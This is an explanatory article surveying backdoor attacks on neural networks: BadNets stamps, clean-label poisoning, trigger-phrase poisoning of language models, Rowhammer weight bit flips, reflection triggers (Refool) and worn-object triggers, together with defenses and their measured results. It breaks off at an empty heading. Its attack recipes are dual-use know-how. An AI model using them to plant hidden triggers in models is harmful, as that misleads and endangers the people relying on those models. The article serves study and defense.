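# Triggerless and natural backdoors in neural networks: reflections, dropout and flipped memory bits

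## What a backdoor attacker has to control

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network. The model gives the attacker's output under a condition the attacker chose, and otherwise works normally. In the best-known kind, the attacker secretly adds doctored examples to the training data, and the condition is an artificial mark on the input, called the trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph. Some later attacks do without the artificial mark or the doctored data, and occasionally without both.

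The names of these attacks can make them sound less demanding than they are. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses reflections in glass as the trigger, which removes the artificial mark, but the attacker still has to put reflection images into the training data. Attacks that flip bits in a finished model's weights need no access to training, but most still need a trigger on the input, as in *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). Judging which requirements an attack removes takes a baseline, and the usual one is the poisoning attack BadNets.

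### Classifiers, weights and training

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Between image and scores lie layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this for layer i as

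a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the outputs of the previous layer, w_i the weights, b_i the biases and φ the non-linear function. The designer settles the number and size of the layers beforehand. What the model learns is in the weights and biases.

Training sets the weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs. Before relying on a model, its user normally measures its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples not used in training. Those examples are unmarked, so a rule that applies only to marked images does not affect the validation score.

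### The BadNets attack

Gu and colleagues considered a user who cannot afford to train a large model and hires an outside company to do it. The user specifies the architecture, gets the weights back, and accepts them if the model reaches some accuracy threshold on a validation set the trainer never sees. A malicious trainer cannot change the architecture but can do anything else that passes this test, including adding training examples, changing labels, adjusting the learning settings, and writing weights by hand.

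The trainer copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, and labels the copies with the target class, the output the attacker wants. The trainer then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network on it. Each stamped copy differs from its correctly labelled original only by the stamp, so the network can fit both labels only by associating the stamp with the target class.

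Gu and colleagues ran their first experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so none of those images could set off the backdoor by accident. They trained a separate single-pixel model for each of the 90 ways one digit can be mislabeled as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained model, and in some cases fell. The models gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of digits stamped with the pixel.

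A harder test used 8,612 images of traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning). The attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs as speed limits when they carried the trigger, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The model did so for 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

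Average accuracy makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A user who knew what accuracy honest training should achieve on each class might have become suspicious, but one who checked only overall accuracy against a threshold probably would not have.

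In the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A defender who doesn't have the trigger would have trouble finding these neurons, because they stay inactive on clean images. The backdoor also still had an effect after some retraining. After a simulated user adapted a backdoored model to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In a model without a backdoor, adapted the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

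### Counting successes

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay close to the accuracy of a model without the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output when the attack is active.

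Papers differ on which inputs belong in that share. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test input, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the model and t the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over all test inputs instead. A perfectly accurate model with no backdoor and ten equally common classes scores 0% by the first definition and 10% by the survey's, because a tenth of the images really are in the target class. The BadNets figure of 90.3% covers only stop signs, so it doesn't show whether the same yellow square would make the model misclassify a warning sign as a speed limit sign.

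### Changed labels and clean labels

The stamped images in BadNets have false labels, which a person can see. Turner and colleagues tested how much searching it would take to find such images. They hid 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, trained a small classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the full set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, several of them obviously mislabelled.

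Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every training label correct. The attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack in this way, only one class exceeded 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. The network can learn to classify a stamped photograph of a bird from the bird alone, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. Turner and colleagues then distorted the poisoned images slightly, so that a person would still see a bird but the bird would be harder for the network to learn from than the stamp. Clean-label attacks still generally need more poisoned data than label-changing ones and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

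### An attacker who reaches only the data

The attacker in BadNets, who trains the model, is unusually powerful. Much of the later literature assumes an attacker who can add or alter training examples but takes no part in the training itself. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version, in which the attacker changes a small portion of the images and their labels without knowing the training algorithm or the victim's model. The poisoned share of the training set, called the poisoning rate, ranges from 0.5% to 50% in the experiments the paper tabulates from earlier work, and the upper end seems unrealistic outside a laboratory.

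For large models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights and biases) from scratch, mixing in a fixed number of documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the training text included 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so the extra clean data had not weakened the attack. Producing gibberish is a modest goal, and a related backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text. Still, an attacker who can publish web pages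 can plausibly place 250 documents, while placing half of a training set would be much harder.

### Five questions

The two attackers differ in ways that five questions bring out, and the same questions apply to attacks that involve no poisoned data.

| Question | Malicious trainer (BadNets) | Attacker who reaches only the data |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker alter? | Training images and labels; if useful, learning settings or the weights themselves | A portion of the training images, with or without their labels |
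| At what stage? | Before and during training | Before training |
| With what knowledge? | Architecture, training data and procedure, but not the user's validation set | Often nothing about the model |
| What must be present at the input? | The trigger | The trigger |
| What could the defender inspect? | The returned weights, and the model's behaviour on clean inputs | The same, and the poisoned data |

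The last row matters because some defenses require data that the defender may not have. Turner and colleagues' search for bad labels works only if the defender has the poisoned training set. The user in the BadNets scenario does not have it, because the doctored copies never leave the trainer's machines. Abbasi and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who tamper with the weights of a finished model. Filtering the training data cannot reveal a later change, so the defender needs a record of where the model came from and some check on the weights.

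Sources differ on how much a "white-box" attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Papers on bit flips usually assume less knowledge. Rakin and colleagues' attacker knows the architecture and every weight but has never seen the training data, and white-box access has that meaning here.

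NIST also describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test input. This description fits BadNets and most attacks derived from it. An attacker who controls only one of the two generally needs something else, such as exact knowledge of the weights or a program running on the same machine as the model.

### Two meanings of "natural", two of "triggerless"

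A natural trigger is something that could occur in an ordinary scene, such as a reflection in a window, a pair of sunglasses or a mug, but someone still planted the backdoor it activates. A naturally occurring backdoor, by contrast, is a trigger-like weakness that the model picked up in ordinary training, with no attacker involved, so a search for poisoned data will find nothing. Natural triggers carry a risk for the attacker, because people who have never heard of the attack can activate the backdoor just by wearing sunglasses, and each accidental activation is a chance for someone to notice. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their trigger in a corner of the image that was otherwise always dark.

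A triggerless attack succeeds on an input nobody has modified, but the term covers quite different attacks. Some use dropout, a technique that switches off neurons at random, so a chance event inside the model activates the attack. Any input may then get the attacker's answer, but the attacker cannot predict which query will. Other attackers choose a specific input in advance, such as a single photograph, and make the model misclassify it. NIST calls this targeted poisoning when the attacker does it through training data, but bit flips can do it too. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these "sample-wise" attacks from backdoors because a backdoor must work on any input that carries the trigger. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the distinction matters little to someone who relies on the model's answer for that one photograph.

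The term "inference-time" can refer to different kinds of attack. Abbasi and colleagues use "inference-time injection" for attacks that craft a new trigger for each input while the model is running. In the bit-flip literature, an inference-time backdoor is one that the attacker installs by changing a finished model's weights in memory while the model is in use.

### How a computer stores a weight

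A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its effect on a weight can be trivial or ruinous, depending on how the computer represents the number.

Quantized models store weights as small integers, often 8 bits long, to save memory and time. In the usual format, two's complement, the eight bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. So 5 is 00000101. Flipping the leftmost bit, the sign bit, gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. Flipping only the rightmost bit of 5 gives 4.

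The model then multiplies the integer by a step size that the whole layer shares. Rakin and colleagues set the step to the layer's largest original weight divided by 127. If that largest weight was 1.27, the step is 0.01, and flipping the sign bit moves a weight from 0.05 to −1.23. An 8-bit integer must stay between −128 and 127, so with this step no flip can move a weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27.

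Full-precision models have no such ceiling. They typically store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 bits for a fraction, known as the mantissa. The value is

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The number 0.75 is 2^−1 × 1.5, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary) and its fraction is 0.5. Li and colleagues work through what single flips do to it:

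| Bit flipped | What changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 becomes 1 | −0.75 |
| Second fraction bit | fraction goes from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | exponent goes from 126 to 127 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | exponent goes from 126 to 254 | about 2.55 × 10^38 |

A weight of 10^38 dominates every other term in its neuron's sum. According to Li and colleagues, flipping the highest exponent bit makes the model malfunction entirely, which works for sabotage but immediately exposes a backdoor, while flipping a fraction bit changes the weight too little to create one. Their one-bit backdoor relies on a change of intermediate size.

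Most of these attacks rely on a hardware fault called Rowhammer. A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every row at short intervals. When a program accesses one row very many times in quick succession, the electrical activity can flip bits in physically adjacent rows before the next rewrite. The program never accesses the data it corrupts, so the fault bypasses the protections that normally keep programs out of each other's memory. Only some cells can be flipped, and Li and colleagues describe them as sparse and unpredictably placed, so an attacker cannot choose just any bit. Vulnerable chips are common, however. *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017) reports that the first systematic study found the fault in 110 of 129 memory modules made between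 2008 and 2014. Mutlu (2023), who co-wrote that study, said in *Retrospective* that the problem had become much worse as manufacturers shrank the cells, and that nobody had yet found an efficient and completely secure fix. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported flips on all 15 tested chips of the newer DDR5 generation, made between 2021 and 2024.

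## Reflections as triggers

A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint reflection of the scene on the photographer's side. Liu and colleagues used such reflections as the trigger for a clean-label poisoning attack they named Refool. The attacker adds reflections to some training photographs of the target class. To anyone checking the data, these look like correctly labelled photographs taken through glass. A model trained on them then assigns a photograph of something else to the target class when the attacker adds a reflection to it.

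### How Refool makes a reflection

The attack uses no glass and no camera. Liu and colleagues combine two ordinary photographs on a computer, with a formula for how a pane mixes two scenes:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the clean photograph, x_R is the photograph that supplies the reflection, and k is a small grid of weights called a kernel. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of x_R with a sum of nearby pixels weighted by k. Refool uses three kinds of kernel, for three situations in front of a real window.

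- **Same focal plane.** The object behind the glass and the reflected scene are equally sharp. The kernel shrinks to a single number α, which dims the reflection. The program draws α at random between 0.05 and 0.4.
- **Out of focus.** The camera focuses on the object, so the reflection blurs. The weights follow a bell curve, exp(−d²/(2σ)²), where d is the distance from the kernel's centre and σ, between 1 and 5, sets the width of the blur.
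- **Thick glass.** The pane reflects the scene more than once, so a shifted second copy appears beside the first. The kernel has two non-zero weights, 3 to 8 pixels apart, with α between 0.15 and 0.35.

Take one pixel of a traffic sign, with brightness 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the same position the reflected photograph has brightness 0.80. The pixels to its immediate left and right have 0.20, and a pixel five places away has 0.60. With some made-up weights, the three kernels give:

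| Kernel | Sum | New brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Same focal plane, α = 0.25 | 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Blur, weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Thick glass, weights 0.25 and 0.15, shift of 5 | 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 | 0.69 |

A real blur would draw on many more neighbours than two. In every case the pixel gets brighter, because the formula only adds light.

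Unlike BadNets, Refool varies its trigger. Both the reflected photograph and the kernel change from image to image, so there is no fixed pattern for the network to memorize or for a defender to search for.

### Choosing 200 photographs from 5,000

Some photographs make poor reflections. If the reflected image is too small the network may not learn it, and if it is too strong a person will notice it. Liu and colleagues drew 5,000 candidates at random from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday photographs, and looked for 200 good ones by repeated trial. Each round has four steps:

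1. Take the 200 candidates with the highest scores. All scores start out equal, so the first choice is random.
2. Add each of the 200 to one training image, with a randomly chosen kernel.
3. Train a classifier on the resulting data.
4. Add the 200 reflections to held-out images from the other classes. A candidate earns a point each time the classifier puts such an image in the target class. Candidates that sat out the round get the median score, which improves their chances of a turn in the next.

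The search used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and ResNet-34, a 34-layer network. Nine rounds were enough to find effective reflections, although they can cover at most 1,800 of the 5,000 candidates, so the 200 chosen are probably not the best available.

An attacker can choose the reflection photographs in advance by testing them on another dataset and model, without knowing the victim's. Liu and colleagues chose 200 photographs using a dataset of German traffic signs, then reused them to attack four other datasets and a second architecture.

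### Success rates and their cost

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues added reflections to 20% of the target-class images. To test the attack, they added one of the 200 reflections to a test image and counted a success if the model put the image in the target class.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Share of all data poisoned | Attack success | Clean accuracy (honest model → backdoored) |
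|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, German signs | 13 | 4,772 | 3.16% | 91.67% | 87.40% → 86.30% |
| BelgiumTSC, Belgian signs | 11 | 3,556 | 2.31% | 85.70% | 99.89% → 99.51% |
| CTSRD, Chinese signs | 22 | 2,028 | 0.91% | 91.70% | 97.11% → 95.01% |
| PubFig, faces | 60 | 5,181 | 0.57% | 81.30% | 91.31% → 91.12% |
| ImageNet subset, objects | 12 | 12,406 | 3.27% | 82.11% | 91.78% → 90.32% |
| The same, with a DenseNet model | 12 | 12,406 | 3.27% | 75.16% | 93.01% → 92.63% |

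The attacker poisons only about 18 photographs for the Chinese signs and about 30 for the faces. The datasets are small too. Liu and colleagues dropped every traffic sign image under 100 pixels high or wide, which left 13 classes of German signs. The full German collection, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use it in *BackdoorBench*, has 43 classes and 39,209 training images.

Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points in these runs, all of which targeted the first class on the list. With four other target classes on the German signs, the attack's success rate stayed between 87.98% and 91.81%, but clean accuracy dropped as low as 81.29%, about six points below that of the model without a backdoor.

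The kind of kernel made only a modest difference. Sharp reflections alone succeeded on 87.30% of the German test signs, blurred ones on 90.46% and double ones on 90.33%. The random mixture did best. Adding reflections to more target-class images raised the success rate until about 40% of them were poisoned, and then it levelled off.

Reflections also cause errors in models without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues show photographs with real reflections that an ordinary classifier got wrong, including a black bear that it labelled a rocking chair with 82% confidence. A clean model would therefore assign some reflected test images to the target class, and images that truly belong to that class also seem to count as successful attacks. Liu and colleagues don't report how often a clean model assigns the same reflected images to the target class, which would have measured both effects. The two effects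 are unlikely to explain much of a 90% success rate, since a clean model's errors would normally be spread across many classes.

### The weak showing of BadNets

When run on the same datasets for comparison, BadNets succeeded on 11.40% to 42.86% of test images, far below the results in its original paper.

The most likely explanation for BadNets' weak results is that Liu and colleagues ran it without its false labels. They define the whole problem as a clean-label one and give a single poisoning rate, 20% of the target class, for all four attacks they compare. BadNets was similarly weak when Turner and colleagues restricted it to correct labels. However, Liu and colleagues also write that they used each attack's published settings, which for BadNets would include false labels. They refer the reader to the appendix for details, but it covers Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack and SIG,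 a clean-label attack that overlays faint stripes, and not BadNets.

Researchers who kept the false labels reported much higher success rates. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports 100% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 10% of the data poisoned. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) also reports 100% on the German signs. Image cropping may have widened the difference, because Liu and colleagues enlarged their sign and face datasets with random crops and rotations. These can cut off a stamp in the corner but cannot remove a reflection that covers the picture. The *Anti-Backdoor Learning* experiments omitted such alterations from the attacks because they weaken backdoors.

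So the low BadNets scores are poor evidence that a reflection is a stronger trigger than a stamp. The two clean-label attacks are fairer comparisons, and Refool beat both on every dataset. Turner and colleagues' attack scored 46.25% to 78.67%, and SIG scored 51.89% to 73.26%. Both attacks depend heavily on how much data is poisoned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports 48.18% for SIG and 1.78% for Turner and colleagues' attack when only 10% of the target class is poisoned. On the German signs, at least, Refool stayed ahead of Turner and colleagues' attack at every poisoning rate that Liu and colleagues tried.

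### The original defense tests

Liu and colleagues concluded that Refool resists the leading defenses of its time. They first tested it against fine-tuning, in which the defender keeps training the suspect model on clean data to try to make it forget the backdoor. They set aside 10% of the clean German training images and retrained only the model's last layer. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 78.3% to 20% after one epoch (a single pass through the data), and SIG's fell from 73% to 25% after four. Refool's was still above 60% after 15. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reflections being a basic kind of visual feature, which is harder to erase than an arbitrary pattern.

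Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, since a backdoor may use them. Removing 60% of the neurons in one late layer cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack to 8.3%, and removing 50% cut SIG's to 16.5%. Refool's success rate stayed much higher until 80% of the neurons were removed.

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a finished model without knowing the trigger. For each class, it computes the smallest change that would make the model assign images from other classes to that class. An anomaly index above 2 means that one class is unusually easy to reach, which suggests a backdoor. Refool models stayed below 2 on all five datasets, plausibly because a varied reflection spread over the whole image, unlike a stamp, does not give the search a small change to find.

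The last defender knows that the trigger is a reflection. Liu and colleagues ran a reflection-removal program, published in 2018, on the poisoned training images and then trained a new model. On the German signs, success fell only from 91.67% to 85.01%. That figure appears in the main paper, and it is the smallest drop of the six. The appendix has the others:

| Dataset | Success before removal | After removal |
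|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| Chinese signs | 91.70% | 83.09% |
| Faces | 81.30% | 68.42% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet subset, DenseNet | 75.16% | 28.07% |

On the object photographs, the most varied of the five datasets, the program cut the attack's success by more than half. Liu and colleagues attribute this to natural noise in those images and suggest making the reflection more intense, but that would also make it easier to see. Newer programs might do better, though researchers were still working on complex reflections six years later (*Adaptive Language-Aware Image Reflection Removal Network*, 2026).

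### Later defenses

Refool held up much less well in other hands. One of its creators, Xingjun Ma, was also among the researchers behind Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method for a defender who has the backdoored model and a little clean data. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model, which becomes the "teacher". The original model, the "student", then trains on the same clean data with an extra term in its loss:

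loss = classification loss + β × (distance between the student's and teacher's attention maps)

An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. The method computes it by squaring the layer's activations and adding them up at each position. The number β sets how strongly training pushes the student to imitate the teacher. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and imitation weakens the student's response further.

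Li, Lyu and colleagues trained a Refool model on German traffic signs, poisoned 8% of the data, and gave each defense 5% of the clean training data.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.16% | 82.38% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.38% | 80.34% |
| Fine-pruning | 63.49% | 80.64% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 8.76% | 78.84% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 3.18% | 80.73% |

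Mode connectivity repair uses clean data to train a continuous path of models between two copies of the backdoored model, then selects a model partway along that path.

Plain fine-tuning worked surprisingly well against Refool for Li, Lyu and colleagues, though it had seemed to fail when Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, in very small steps. Li, Lyu and colleagues started with steps a thousand times larger, and also cropped, flipped and partly masked the images. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared partial and full retraining directly. Retraining only the final classifier lowered a reflection backdoor's success rate from 79.2% to 77.0%, while retraining the whole network lowered it to 12.4%. In a separate test, fine-pruning lowered a 99.8% success rate by 89.1 points. Unlike Refool's attacker, the one in *TrojanZoo* trains the model and confines the reflection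 to a small patch, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. Still, these results together suggest that Refool survived fine-tuning largely because Liu and colleagues left most of the network unchanged.

Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images with their labels blended in proportion, produced a similar reversal. When Liu and colleagues applied it while training on the poisoned data, the attack's success rate only fell to 87.08%. When Li, Lyu and colleagues applied it afterwards, on clean data, the rate fell to 8.76%. Masking out a small square of each image left it at 91.86%. They concluded that such alterations weaken a backdoor only when the altered images resemble its trigger. A blend of two photographs looks a lot like a reflection, so training on clean blends may teach the model that a faint second scene doesn't decide the class.

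These repairs all start from a finished model. A defender who also has the training data can look for the poisoned images, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) plots the model's internal responses, and Refool's poisoned images are clearly separated from the clean ones. Refool also had to poison 2% of the training data to work at all well in those experiments, which the paper describes as a much larger share than its own attacks required. But separation in a plot doesn't guarantee that an automatic filter will find the right images. Wu and colleagues tested two filters that rely on such separation against a range of backdoor attacks and found both quite ineffective.

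Anti-Backdoor Learning exploits how quickly networks learn triggers. Early in training, the loss usually falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The defense widens this gap, sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and later trains the model to unlearn them. The experiments covered ten attacks but not Refool. The most similar attack tested was Blend, which overlays a second image on the whole picture. The defense reduced the average success rate of the ten attacks to 7.69% on CIFAR-10, but Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time there and 24.59% of the time on the German signs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* suggests that such a trigger is hard to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. If that is right, Refool's reflections would probably be hard to isolate too.

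### Digital reflections and real glass

Liu and colleagues added every reflection digitally, both in training and at test time. Their attacker therefore has to edit the image between the camera and the model, or submit an edited file. This is realistic for a website that accepts uploads, but much less so for a car that reads road signs through its own camera. To attack the car without touching its software, someone would have to make a suitable reflection reach the lens at the right brightness and angle.

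*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) notes that Refool's reflections were produced by image editing and that their effect in real settings needs investigation. It also mentions that models poisoned with digitally altered images have responded to real traffic cones. An attacker using reflections might therefore need real glass only at test time. However, a reflection's appearance varies more than a cone's with the light and the position of the camera. *FIGhost* (2025), which develops a trigger in fluorescent ink, describes early digital triggers as hard to use in the physical world and very sensitive to surroundings. The physical triggers it lists from earlier work are stickers, traffic cones and laser points.

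Reflections returned as a trigger in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to slow down vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They took a dataset of driving scenes with questions and answers, and added a faint reflection of a person, bicycle, car, motorbike, bus or bird to the front-camera picture in 10% of the training examples. In those examples, they also put a long irrelevant passage before the answer, either the opening of a funny story or a notice that the model needed updating. A model that repeats the passage takes longer to reach its answer.

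The reflections were again digital, and the results were weak for an attack that changes labels. The success rate is how often the model produced the passage when the reflection was present. For Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters), it ranged from 0% with a reflected person and the funny story to 45.79% with a reflected car and the update notice. For LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion parameters), it ranged from 13.37% to 42.91%. More poisoning raised the success rate considerably. With bicycle reflections, LLaMA-Adapter's rate was 2.87% at 5% poisoning and 70.92% at 20%.

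The delay was modest. In the example Liu, Wang and colleagues give, the average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. They did not measure the effect on driving or test any defenses, but this poison would be much easier to find than Refool's, because anyone reading the training answers would repeatedly see the same irrelevant passage.

### Innocent reflections

A backdoor that responds to reflections in general would go off by accident whenever a camera was behind a window. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, because they tested only the 200 photographs they had selected. However, for the Chinese signs they poisoned about 18 training images with one reflection each, so the model saw at most about 18 of the 200 reflected photographs during training. The attack succeeded 91.70% of the time in tests that drew from all 200, so most of the successes must have come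 from reflections that were new to the model. It had apparently learned something that the chosen photographs have in common. How far this extends to reflections from an arbitrary shop window is uncertain, since the selection favoured photographs that work unusually well.

The driving experiments support the same conclusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on reflections of one kind of object and tested them with others. A model that had learned to react to reflected bicycles also reacted strongly to reflected motorbikes. Reflections of unrelated objects had much less effect but sometimes still triggered the long answer. The researchers infer that the model had partly learned to react to any unusual reflection.

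Such loose triggers would make the attack easier, because the attacker wouldn't need an exact image at test time. They would also let a defender test for a reflection backdoor by overlaying arbitrary photographs on clean test images and checking whether the model's answers concentrate in one class. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a related remedy, which they have not tried. They would train the model on images with harmless reflections and correct labels, so that a reflection no longer predicts the label.

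## Ordinary objects and unplanned weaknesses

Wearing sunglasses is an easier way to fool another person's camera than arranging a reflection in the lens. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 photographs without a trigger and 2,670 with one.

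### Which objects worked

The attack used the BadNets method, but with real photographs in place of copies of images with a trigger stamped on them. All the photographs were labelled as one target person. The attacker needs access only to the training data, but must have photographs in which people the system will recognise are wearing the object.

Wenger and colleagues took three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last layers on the volunteers' pictures, with a quarter of the training data poisoned. Their success rate is the share of test photographs showing the trigger that the model assigned to the target person. Models without a backdoor scored about 10%, presumably on photographs of the target person. Each cell gives attack success first and clean accuracy second:

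| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

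Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. That is fair for sunglasses, but not for the stickers and tattoos, which lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about ten points.

An attacker may be unable to poison a quarter of the data, so the researchers also tested a weaker one, such as a dishonest crowdworker. They mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures, made one of the public figures the target, and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs but none of the public figures'. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the stickers and 68% for the tape. The attacker doesn't even need to photograph people wearing the trigger, because models trained on pictures with sunglasses or a bandana added digitally responded about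 as well to people wearing real ones.

### Why the earrings failed

Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored classifiers and found that a trigger's size matters more than the poisoning rate. But size does not explain why the earrings failed as triggers, because the tattoos worked and were about as small. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position. They mapped the image regions that most influenced the models' answers and found them concentrated on the face, while earrings hang at its edge.

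They checked this by moving the objects. Editing the earring onto the middle of the face raised the success rate against VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck lowered it to 72% and 81%, respectively.

With sunglasses worn at the neck, the attack on DenseNet succeeded 100% of the time, but the model's clean accuracy was only 82%. Wenger and colleagues believe that a model that can't make much use of an off-face trigger instead learns to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target person. It then misidentifies people who aren't wearing the trigger, often as the target. This inflates the attack's success rate and would also alert anyone who tested the model. The same effect probably contributed to the earrings' 85% success rate on DenseNet, where clean accuracy was 63%.

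### Triggers that move

A worn object's position varies from image to image, which is a problem for a backdoor trained on a fixed stamp. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained BadNets models on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also lowered the success rate sharply, while brightening them made no difference. The poisoned images all showed the same pattern in the same corner, so training did little to make the network respond to other versions.

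This fragility suggests that altering each image before classifying it could be an easy defense. Flipping images left to right cut BadNets' success against a VGG-19 network from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Flipping did nothing against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose trigger was symmetrical. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding it at random worked against both attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

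The attacker can counter these defenses with equally little effort. When Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time against both defenses. They also printed some images with the trigger and photographed the prints from different distances. In the few examples they show, the model trained on varied triggers always predicted the attacker's chosen label, while the ordinary BadNets model never did.

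Wenger and colleagues' training data already had this variety. Their volunteers wore the objects in different settings, and the training program also flipped, rotated and shifted the photographs, which is probably why the triggers worked so well in new conditions. A bandana still worked 95% of the time on faces taken from new video footage.

### Accidental activation

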